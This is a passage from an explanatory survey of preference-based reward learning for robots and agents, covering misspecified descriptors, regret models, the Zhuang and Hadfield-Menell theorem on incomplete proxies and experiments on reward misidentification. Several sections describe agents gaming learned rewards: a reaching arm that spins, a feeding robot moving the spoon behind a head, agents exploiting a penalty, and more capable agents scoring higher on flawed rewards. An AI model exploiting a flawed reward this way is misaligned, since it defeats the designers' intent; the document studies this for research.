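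Order also matters when people judge what an agent does. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), participants assessed whether agents behaved respectfully. Some considered whether an agent had picked up garbage before collecting an apple, or had entered an area that another agent had already visited. No single state contains that information unless it includes a record of the past.

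Bewley and Lecue add that the way researchers present trajectories can affect the answers. If people watch two videos one after the other, the first may influence how they judge the second. Within a video, the later parts are easier to remember. Bewley and Lecue therefore played their videos side by side, on a loop and with no time limit, hoping to reduce the peak-end effect. It is unclear how large this effect is for robot videos. According to *PREFAB* (2026), most studies of the peak-end rule concern single, discrete experiences, not continuous episodes with overlapping events.

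A designer who knows which order matters can often restore lost information about order fairly easily. One way is to use features of the whole trajectory, such as the final distance. Another is to add a memory to the state. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) gives the example of a diner who wants dessert after the main course. A reward machine, a small program that tracks which events have occurred, can record that the diner has eaten the main course and give a reward for dessert only after that. If the state includes this record, the total reward is again a sum over moments, and ordinary reinforcement learning can use it.

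### Lost context

A feature may also matter in some situations and not in others. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The person cares equally about safety in both cases, but the distance to the stove matters more when the stove is hot.

A linear score has trouble with this, as the coffee example shows. Suppose a person wants the cup to stay far from the laptop only when the cup is full. Moving the path from 10 cm to 30 cm away adds 2 to the true reward with a full cup and nothing with an empty one. The person will choose the wider path 88% of the time when the cup is full and 50% when it is empty. If the training data contain equal numbers of both cases, a model that is given only the distance will predict 69% for each.

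Adding fullness to the descriptor as a separate feature does not help. The cup is equally full in both motions of a pair, so the new term cancels out when the model subtracts one score from the other. The descriptor needs a feature that combines fullness with distance, such as their product.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn such combinations from data. Each of their "calibrated features" takes an ordinary feature and the full state, and returns an adjusted value. With the stove off, for example, every distance should give the same value. In simulation, their method predicted preferences up to 15% better than the best alternative with only 5 to 10 preference comparisons for the new reward. However, this test favoured the method, because the simulated people had preferences of exactly the form it assumes.

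The study with real people had only twelve participants, but it is more informative about what descriptors lose. Participants taught a simulated robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. In blind ratings, they scored the calibrated features significantly higher than the original ones. For the distance from a person, six participants shared a general preference and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and five had their own variants. A calibrated feature learned from one participant could therefore be wrong for another, even though both care about the same distances.

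### The wrong formula

In the coffee example, the linear model fails even when the descriptor includes both fullness and distance and so leaves out nothing relevant. Preference learning is misspecified if no reward model of the kind being fitted can match the person's preferences. An insufficient descriptor always causes misspecification, but it can also occur with a sufficient one.

Bewley and Lecue replace the linear formula with a decision tree. The tree divides states and actions into regions using tests such as whether the distance is at least 15 cm, and each region has its own reward. It can therefore express "about 20 cm is right" by rewarding distances between 15 and 25 cm and penalising the rest. But a trajectory's score is still a sum of these rewards, so it depends only on how many moments fall in each region, not on their order.

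Discounting can be misspecified too. Most algorithms reduce the value of a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that people in experiments sometimes reverse their preferences as time passes, for example when a tempting reward gets close. A constant factor can't produce these reversals, but hyperbolic discounting can, with a reward's value falling steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows.

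### What people respond to when they answer

Even the right reward gives wrong predictions if people don't base their choices on its sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

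V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V*(s) is the highest total reward still available from state s.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible. A descriptor that records only summed reward cannot distinguish the two clips, so it also needs to show where each clip started and ended.

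Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a delivery game in which a van drives across a grid, earning 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. They taught participants the rewards first, so the true reward was known. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position relative to its start.

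The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond roughly to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model predicts better than summed reward, but neither predicts individual answers well.

With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, Knox and colleagues collected part of the data in a second round specifically to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without that data.

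More answers do not always identify the right reward. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step does not change the summed-reward model's predictions for clips of equal length. But if the constant changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Under the summed-reward model, no number of comparisons between equal-length clips can show which reward is right. The regret model can distinguish the two, and Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from people who follow it, it always recovers a reward with the right optimal policies.

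This proof assumes that people know what the best behaviour is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often don't. In their example, a person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to a treasure, and so prefers the clip where it goes left. A regret-based algorithm given the real layout will infer that the person values the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's estimate of future reward, V, to the summed reward, and have the algorithm learn V along with the reward.

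| Score for a clip | Formula | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σ r | Ignores what happens after the clip |
| Negative regret | Σ r + V*(end) − V*(start) | Has correct beliefs about what is possible |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(end) | Has beliefs about the future, which may be wrong |

They prove that, if people's choices between clips are consistent with their wider preferences and their beliefs about the future, then whenever a reward and V together fit those choices, the reward expresses what those people want. They support the method with proofs and simulations, not with human answers, and the algorithm has to learn V as well as the reward from the same data.

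Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing complete motions. If two motions start in the same state, have predictable results and end when the task ends, summed reward and regret give the same predictions. These conditions hold for two complete runs in which the robot arm carries the same cup across the same table, but not for one- or two-second clips from the middle of a longer run.

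## What happens when behaviour is optimised against an incomplete descriptor?

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts people's choices between existing behaviours. A model that passes this test can still fail badly when an agent then searches for the behaviour with the highest score.

Suppose a person's score for a motion rises by 1 for every 10 cm between the arm and the laptop and falls by 1 for every 10 degrees the cup tilts, but the descriptor records only the distance. In a typical training pair, one motion stays 20 cm farther from the laptop than the other, and their tilts differ by 2 degrees. The model predicts that the person will choose the farther motion 88% of the time. The true figure is 86% or 90%, depending on which motion tilts the cup less, so hardly anyone would notice the omission.

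Now the robot searches all the motions it can make. It finds that turning the cup on its side lets it fold its wrist and gain another 10 cm of clearance. The model's score rises by 1, but the true score falls by 8 because it also subtracts 9 for the 90 degrees of tilt. No training motion tipped the cup that far, so the test could not reveal the problem. A model can have high predictive accuracy on average over the behaviours in the data and still be wrong about the one behaviour the search selects, which may be unlike any of them.

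Optimising against an incomplete descriptor is a familiar problem in evolutionary computation. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes Karl Sims's early attempts to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Sims rewarded forward motion, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell or somersaulted forwards. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often score higher on a flawed reward but lower on the true one.

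### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an omission must eventually do harm. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. A constraint, like a budget, limits how much of everything the world can contain. The agent maximises a proxy, an objective that covers only some of the attributes and increases with each one it covers.

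In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and the system raises revenue and engagement equally.

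| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first, leaving something out of the descriptor does no harm because the system gives up something plentiful for something scarce. Past the midpoint, it loses more than it gains. True utility falls by 1.9 points as the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points, and the proxy gives no sign of when to stop optimising.

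### What the theorem requires

Utility bottoms out at 14.1 in this example if the attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It says that maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any level u, however low, under two conditions:

- For every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
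- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The proof is short. Because the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy value in the set. In that state, the agent could still give up a little of an omitted attribute to increase one that the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy above its highest value in the set, so the proxy's overall maximum must lie outside the set. An agent that gets close enough to that maximum therefore has to leave the set, and utility drops below u. This holds for every method of optimisation and every choice of proxy attributes that leaves at least one out.

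Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine these in the sensitivity of an attribute,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is utility, C is the constraint function and sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. This is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on the attribute. If utility and cost both add up across attributes, it's enough that each sensitivity never rises and shrinks to zero as the attribute grows, and that marginal costs stay above some positive minimum.

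The condition fails if both utility and the budget are weighted sums. Attributes then trade off at a fixed rate, so pursuing one attribute could help forever or do harm from the first step. The theorem therefore doesn't automatically cover linear reward models, although a linear reward can satisfy the condition if each further increase in an attribute uses sufficiently more of the budget than the last.

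Other conditions also fail in practice. Omitted attributes can often get only so bad, as a robot can spill only as much coffee as the cup holds. Whether optimisation does harm overall then depends on the starting point. A recommendation system that started with a utility of 8 would still have improved if it ended at 14.1. Attributes also don't always compete, since a better motor controller might improve both clearance and steadiness until the arm reaches its limits. Real searches also often stop well before the maximum.

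These exceptions make the theorem too pessimistic about many real systems. But it is too optimistic in assuming that the proxy rewards changes in the right direction for everything it includes, since a reward learned from preferences may reward some changes in the wrong direction.

### How to limit the damage

If the agent can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, the problem disappears. The proxy can then be the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting values, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But the agent has to preserve many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

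Alternatively, a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee that true utility improves, because the agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next check. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from omitted attributes goes to the ones in the proxy. They prove that a proxy made from the attributes to which true utility is most sensitive then improves true utility, at least near the current state.

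In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so they are the right proxy at first. All four sensitivities reach 0.1 when every attribute equals 5, which is when the system should stop. The system must also change the attributes slowly enough for the person to react in time.

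Combining both remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the agent keeps the rest constant. This process converges to the best feasible state, but it needs the assumptions of both remedies and a person who knows the sensitivities of attributes that the current proxy omits.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

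Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how poorly a robot can behave when its learned reward predicts preferences accurately. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, and used that reward to answer every preference comparison. The motions being compared came from a trained robot whose actions they randomised to varying degrees. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, and a new robot trained on that reward.

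| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the robot trained on it higher than the robot trained on the true reward. The search had therefore worked, and the fault lay in the learned reward.

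The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Its true reward depends only on the distance from its fingertip to the target and the effort it uses, which five of the reward model's inputs described. Another eight inputs were distractors with no effect on the true reward: the joint angles (as sines and cosines), the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. In the training data, fast motion happened to go with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This barely affected its predictions for ordinary motions, but the robot could collect a large learned reward by spinning much faster than it had in most of the training data.

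The reaching arm performed far better when Tien and colleagues removed the distractors (irrelevant features), and it performed worse the more of them they left in. Accuracy on comparisons changed only slightly. Lengthening a descriptor therefore does not reliably fix a missing feature, because any irrelevant feature can correlate with the reward by accident.

The feeding robot's main error involved a relevant number, so removing irrelevant ones did not help. The input contained the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. In most training motions the spoon approached from the front, so a smaller signed difference meant it was closer. The model learned to reward smaller values even when they were negative, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. Using the unsigned distance as a feature would have prevented this particular mistake.

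The scratching task suggests that some features are worth designing even when the input contains the relevant information. A scratch requires contact with the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force. The network had the data to calculate all of this, but failed to learn it even when it was larger and trained on more comparisons. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

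They also tested a missing feature directly by hiding all information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task. Success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward also couldn't see the food but succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

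### What did not fix it

Larger reward models did not reliably help. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the training motions, but worse on the motions the robot went on to produce. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made its performance even worse, because it learned to exploit the penalty too.

Collecting more feedback as behaviour changes, as Christiano and colleagues advise, did not solve the problem either. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten motions from the latest robot, added comparisons that included them, and updated both the reward and the robot. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted comparisons very well and the robot still performed poorly. They call this experiment preliminary, so it does not show that better-chosen comparisons would fail.

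The learned reward did not fail on every task. On a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, it roughly agreed with the true reward once the training set was large enough. Forward speed was one of the input features, so the model had very little to learn.

No people took part in these experiments, and each result in the table averages only three training runs. People's answers would contain more mistakes, and simulated mistakes made the trained robots perform much worse while accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

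### Can the learner notice that a feature is missing?

Suppose the robot arm's descriptor includes the distance to the table but not the distance to the person. The person pushes the arm away from their body, which also lowers it slightly. A standard learner infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table. But someone who wanted that would have pushed straight down, which takes less effort.

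Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use this wasted effort as a warning sign. In the slightly more general form that they gave two years later, their estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of values that describe a push, and λ is how much people mind the effort. A high β̂ means the features explain the push well.

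For example, suppose an arm has seven joints, so k = 7, and λ = 1. If the squared size of the push is 10 and the weakest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5. If the weakest equivalent push has a squared size of only 1, most of the effort went into something the features do not measure, and β̂ is 0.39.

The robot estimates the probability that its features explain the new push by comparing β̂ with values from earlier pushes where the researchers knew what the person was trying to correct. It changes its weights less when that probability is low, and ignores the push if the probability is zero.

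*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Participants corrected how the robot held a cup or how high it carried the cup. When the descriptor lacked the relevant feature, the robot's final behaviour was significantly closer to the target than with the standard method. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

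For complete demonstrations, the robot considers many combinations of weights w and confidence β, and calculates how well each explains the motion ξ:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(−β w · φ(ξ))

In this formula, w · φ(ξ) is a cost, so lower is better, and w has length 1. If some w makes the demonstration look nearly optimal, the robot infers a high β for that w. If no w does, the probability spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot could then stop and ask what the person wants.

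Another 12 people gave demonstrations. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which the descriptor included, ten of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the descriptor left out, confidence was low for every set of weights.

### Noise or a missing feature?

The method failed when the missing feature correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that they cared about the laptop. This is the same mistake as in the two-feature example in the last section, and β did not indicate it.

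There were also false alarms, in which single demonstrations looked poorly explained even though the descriptor contained the right feature. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the optimal motion was to lower it immediately. Combining all 12 demonstrations recovered the correct weights.

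Carelessness and a feature missing from the descriptor can produce the same data. Suppose somebody picks the motion farther from the laptop in 75 of 100 comparisons. They may care only about the laptop and have made 25 mistakes, or they may have answered consistently, with the cup's tilt outweighing distance from the laptop in the other 25 pairs. If the descriptor omits tilt, the learner may be unable to distinguish these cases.

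Repeating some questions could help, since a careless person, unlike a consistent one, will sometimes change their answer. But repetition leaves fewer answers for new questions, and it fails if people remember what they chose or make the same mistake each time. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more varied input, so that no single wrong explanation fits all of it. They warn that a richer set of possible rewards needs more of this data, because some reward in the set can explain almost any single input. Their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose, such as assuming that they judge by summed reward when they judge by regret.

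Bobu and colleagues tested pushes and demonstrations, which contain much more information than a choice between two motions. Detecting a missing feature would probably take many more comparisons. Even then, the method might not have caught the failures that Tien and colleagues found, because those reward models already fit more than 90% of the comparisons. The clearest evidence of the fault, a spinning arm, appeared only after the robot had trained on the reward.

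## How well do descriptors designed by hand or learned from unlabelled data work?

Because a missing feature can do so much damage, the source of the descriptors matters. Traditionally, people write the features by hand. The main alternative is an algorithm that compresses recordings of behaviour without any human input on what matters in them. Most of the studies that established what these methods can do date from 2013 to 2023.

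### Four features for a car

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) learned how people want a simulated car to drive by asking them to compare pairs of trajectories. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) built on this method and used four features for driving: keeping to a lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions.

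With so few features, the difficult part seems to be choosing good questions. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights w and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer, which removes probability from weights that predicted the answer badly. The rule of Sadigh and colleagues, as Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, is to pick the pair of trajectories A and B with the largest value of

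min { E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] }

where E averages over the current distribution of w. The two terms are the amounts of probability that the two possible answers would remove, and the minimum ensures that the question is useful whichever answer the person gives.

In the coffee example, the laptop owner chooses trajectory B with probability 0.73 and the spill-averse person with probability 0.38. If the robot's user is equally likely to be either, the answer "B" removes about 0.45 of the total probability and the answer "A" removes 0.55. The question's score is the smaller of these amounts, 0.45. But two identical trajectories would score 0.5, the maximum, because each answer has a probability of one half under every w. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, warn that the rule can produce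 such pointless questions. They instead choose the pair with the greatest expected information gain, which is 0.09 bits for our two trajectories and zero for an identical pair.

Choosing each question separately was also slow, taking Bıyık and Sadigh's implementation an average of 79 seconds per question in the driving simulator. Choosing ten questions at a time reduced this to about 5 seconds per question, but the algorithm then needed more questions because it could not use each answer to choose the next one.

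Ten people each answered 150 questions about driving. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible steering, and most participants ended up with very similar weights. Of the two who differed, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

The similarity of the weights could mean that people want much the same thing from a car, or that four features cannot express what they disagree about. The formulas matter here as well as the list. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used a similar list, with this feature for avoiding collisions:

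−exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²))

Δx is the gap between the two cars across the road and Δy is the gap along it. The lanes are 0.17 apart, so a car driving exactly alongside another in the next lane scores −0.82, compared with −1 if the two cars were in the same place. The feature can only represent someone who is comfortable driving alongside other cars by having a smaller weight, which also makes collisions count for less.

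### Writing longer lists

An obvious response is to write more features. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Ashesh Jain and colleagues used 75 features to describe how a robot moves groceries at a checkout: 27 for the arm's configuration, 28 for the movement of the object it carries, and 20 for the object's distance from surrounding surfaces and from its goal.

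Another descriptor records how the carried object relates to the objects nearby. Each object has labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. For every pair of labels, such as "sharp" for the carried object and "fragile" for a neighbour, four numbers record how close the objects come and whether one is above the other. Six labels make 36 ordered pairs, so the descriptor has 144 numbers. Using labels allows a preference learned from one vase to apply to any other fragile object.

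People taught the robot by picking a better trajectory from a ranked list or by moving the arm to improve part of its path. After each correction, the algorithm added the improved trajectory's descriptor minus the old trajectory's descriptor to its weights. An expert also rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5. Jain and colleagues did not train the algorithm on these ratings, but used them to score the trajectory that each method ranked first. The highest possible score was 1.

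| Features | Average score |
|---|---|
| Distances to surrounding surfaces and the goal | 0.75 |
| Relations between objects | 0.76 |
| Configuration of the arm | 0.80 |
| Movement of the carried object | 0.86 |
| All of these | 0.89 |
| No learning, with preferences coded by hand | 0.57 |

Every group was useful alone, and all of them together worked best. Jain and colleagues did not remove groups one at a time from the full set, so their results don't show how much worse the robot would do without a particular group. The movement of the carried object alone came within 0.03 of the full descriptor, so at least some of the groups seem to overlap heavily.

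It can be worth learning the weights even after somebody has designed the features, because some preferences are hard to write as rules. The hand-coded planner had a rule to keep a flower vase upright, but Jain and colleagues found other preferences hard to specify, such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones.

In a separate test, five people trained a real robot on ten tasks. They needed about five corrections and 5.5 minutes per task on average. Five corrections were too few to determine about 200 weights, but the participants stopped once they were satisfied with the top-ranked motion. As with APRIL, finding one good behaviour took much less information than learning a whole preference.

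### Thirty features for a fast jet

With a long list of features, the learner has to work out which ones are relevant. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, tested this with a simulated fast jet. They consulted engineers with experience of aerospace simulation and control, and defined 30 features to cover three tasks without being too specialised for any one. The features include altitude, roll, g-force, engine thrust and the angle between the jet's nose and another aircraft.

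The tasks were to turn and follow an aircraft on a straight path, to chase one that moved erratically, and to approach a runway. The true reward for each task used only some of the 30 features. The learner used up to 1,000 preference comparisons to fit either a neural network or a decision tree of the kind Bewley and Lecue had developed earlier. An agent then planned its actions using the learned reward. On the regret scale below, 0 means the agent did as well as one using the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than one acting at random.

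| Task | Features in the true reward | Regret with a neural network | Regret with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Chase | 4 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Land | 13 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

These are medians over ten runs. The negative value means the agent did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward can sometimes guide the agent more helpfully along the way. Performance changed little when only a quarter of the comparisons were used, and did not drop much until about 20% of the answers were wrong.

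The trees were slightly worse, but a person can read them. The best one for the chase had 17 regions and used all four relevant features. It penalised flying below an altitude of 50, and the agent trained on it broke this limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But it had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, since the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used some irrelevant features, such as closing speed. These may have been harmless or even useful, because closing in is usually a good sign when the aim is to catch up.

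These results are much better than those of Tien and colleagues, whose reward models relied on irrelevant inputs despite learning from far more comparisons. The studies differ in too many ways for us to identify the cause. One plausible reason is that the engineers had already put many quantities into a convenient form. For example, the jet's descriptor contained absolute errors in pitch and heading, whereas the feeding robot's reward model received only a signed difference in position.

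No pilot took part. Programs answered the comparisons using rewards built from the same features, so the descriptor was guaranteed to be sufficient. The study shows that a learner can select well from a good list of features, but it didn't test whether engineers can write a list that covers what pilots care about. Bewley and colleagues expect pilots to disagree about what good handling is, and they spent several hours adjusting the three artificial rewards until the resulting flights looked reasonable.

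### Keeping the features and changing the formula

Some of the difficulty of designing features comes from the linear score, which needs a specially designed feature whenever a person prefers a moderate value to a high or low one. Bıyık and colleagues keep a short descriptor but replace the weighted sum with

R(ξ) = f(φ(ξ))

where f can be almost any smooth function. They represent their uncertainty about f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that trajectories with similar descriptors have similar scores, and the assumed link between two scores weakens roughly as exp(−θ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²), where θ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An answer about one pair of trajectories therefore changes the estimated scores of others like them and has little effect on the rest.

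They tested this with ten people and a robot arm that played a version of mini-golf. Each person assigned different scores to eight targets. The robot did not know where the targets were, and its descriptor contained only the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward on these two numbers can favour hitting harder or further to the right, but it can never favour a target in the middle, because its best shot always lies at the edge of the robot's range.

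| Method (15 questions each) | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, selected questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, selected questions | 74% | 6.9 |

The accuracy figures come from five test questions per person, so the difference between 62% and 74% is about six answers out of 50. The ratings are more persuasive because they measure what the robot does with the reward. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

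With this repair, the designer doesn't have to guess the formula. In the driving simulator, Bıyık and colleagues could use plain quantities such as speed and the distance to the other car without tuning them. But the repair cannot recover information that the descriptor leaves out. The designer also has to choose the units, because distances between descriptors depend on them. If one feature has a much larger range than the others, it will largely determine which trajectories count as similar.

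Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that "there still needs to be a design stage". They consider using the raw trajectory as φ(ξ) unrealistic in most cases, because it has too many dimensions and Gaussian processes need more computation as the descriptor grows.

### Adding a learned feature

Katz and colleagues kept their four designed driving features and added a fifth, computed by a small neural network fitted separately for each person. The total reward was still a weighted sum of the features. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, 70 for training the network and 30 for selecting its best versions. They then answered the same 75 test questions.

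The extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 participants. The exception was the participant whose choices the four designed features already predicted best. In general, accuracy improved least for people whom those four features already described well. Learning more than one extra feature brought no significant further improvement.

The fifth feature also made the reward models more personal. When Katz and colleagues searched for each person's ideal trajectory using only the designed features, the results were almost identical for everyone except one participant, whose car started by reversing. With the fifth feature, the trajectories varied more, and all were safe except the one for the person whom the extra feature had not helped. This suggests that the earlier agreement between drivers was partly a product of the designed features.

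One participant's learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car, a position that the designed collision feature penalises. It also had the same value in front of the other car as behind it. The participant might have had no preference between those two positions, but the network couldn't have represented one because its input included only the distance between the cars. When Katz and colleagues added an input that showed whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the new version of the feature was higher in front.

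A learned feature is therefore still limited by the inputs people choose for it. In the main experiment, the inputs were the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed, which are close to the quantities behind the four designed features. Much of the improvement probably came from a better formula for the same information. A Gaussian process on the four designed features might have produced a similar gain, but Katz and colleagues did not test this.

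The questions with the greatest information gain can look absurd. In one example, a person had to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. The answer helps estimate the weights on lane keeping and collisions, but it reveals little about the finer points of the person's driving style. Katz and colleagues instead found two plausible but different sets of weights and showed the best trajectory for each. These trajectories looked more realistic, but the designed features still determined them. If a person cared about something those features left out, the questions would vary it only by accident.

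Newer work on driving also still needs a designer. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that end-to-end driving systems often rely on predefined styles or need continuous feedback from the user. It proposes multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards separate so that the balance between them can change. Somebody has to choose those rewards, and together they play much the same role as a descriptor.

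### Compressing behaviour without labels

APRIL's clusters, which group similar sensor readings, were an early example of a descriptor that nobody had to design. Autoencoders offer a more flexible way to make one. An encoder e turns a recording x of the agent's behaviour into a short vector, and a decoder d tries to recreate the recording from that vector. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average reconstruction error,

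‖x − d(e(x))‖²

The short vector e(x) then serves as the descriptor. Nobody has to judge the behaviour, so the method needs only recordings, which are usually easy to collect in simulation.

AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019), uses this idea in a quality diversity algorithm. It first runs random controllers, records sensor data from each run and trains an autoencoder on the recordings. The autoencoder's code for each recording determines that controller's place in the archive. The search then alters and tests stored controllers much as MAP-Elites does, but it encodes each new recording to get the descriptor.

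The first random runs may look very unlike the behaviour that the search finds later. AURORA therefore periodically retrains the autoencoder on the larger collection, so the descriptor can change to distinguish new kinds of behaviour as the robot discovers them. Retraining changes the meaning of the codes, so the algorithm has to re-encode every stored recording and rebuild the archive.

Learning descriptors from unlabelled data suits a search whose aim is variety, because the designer doesn't need to know in advance how solutions might differ, only which sensor data to record. The choice of data still matters, since an autoencoder trained on the path of a thrown ball cannot distinguish two arm movements that produce the same path, but one trained on the joint angles can.

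### Reconstruction and relevance

Reconstruction has the same weakness as principal component analysis. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error keeps the same directions, so it also favours whatever varies most, whether or not people care about it.

Images make this worse, because things that take up more of the image tend to contribute more to the error. Suppose a camera films the coffee-carrying arm. Changing the arm's position changes about 2,000 pixels, while tilting the cup changes about 40. If each pixel changes by a similar amount, encoding the arm's position reduces the error 50 times as much as encoding the tilt. If the descriptor has only a few numbers, the autoencoder will probably encode the arm, and perhaps a moving shadow, before the tilt. Two motions that differ only in whether they spill the coffee could then have almost the same descriptor.

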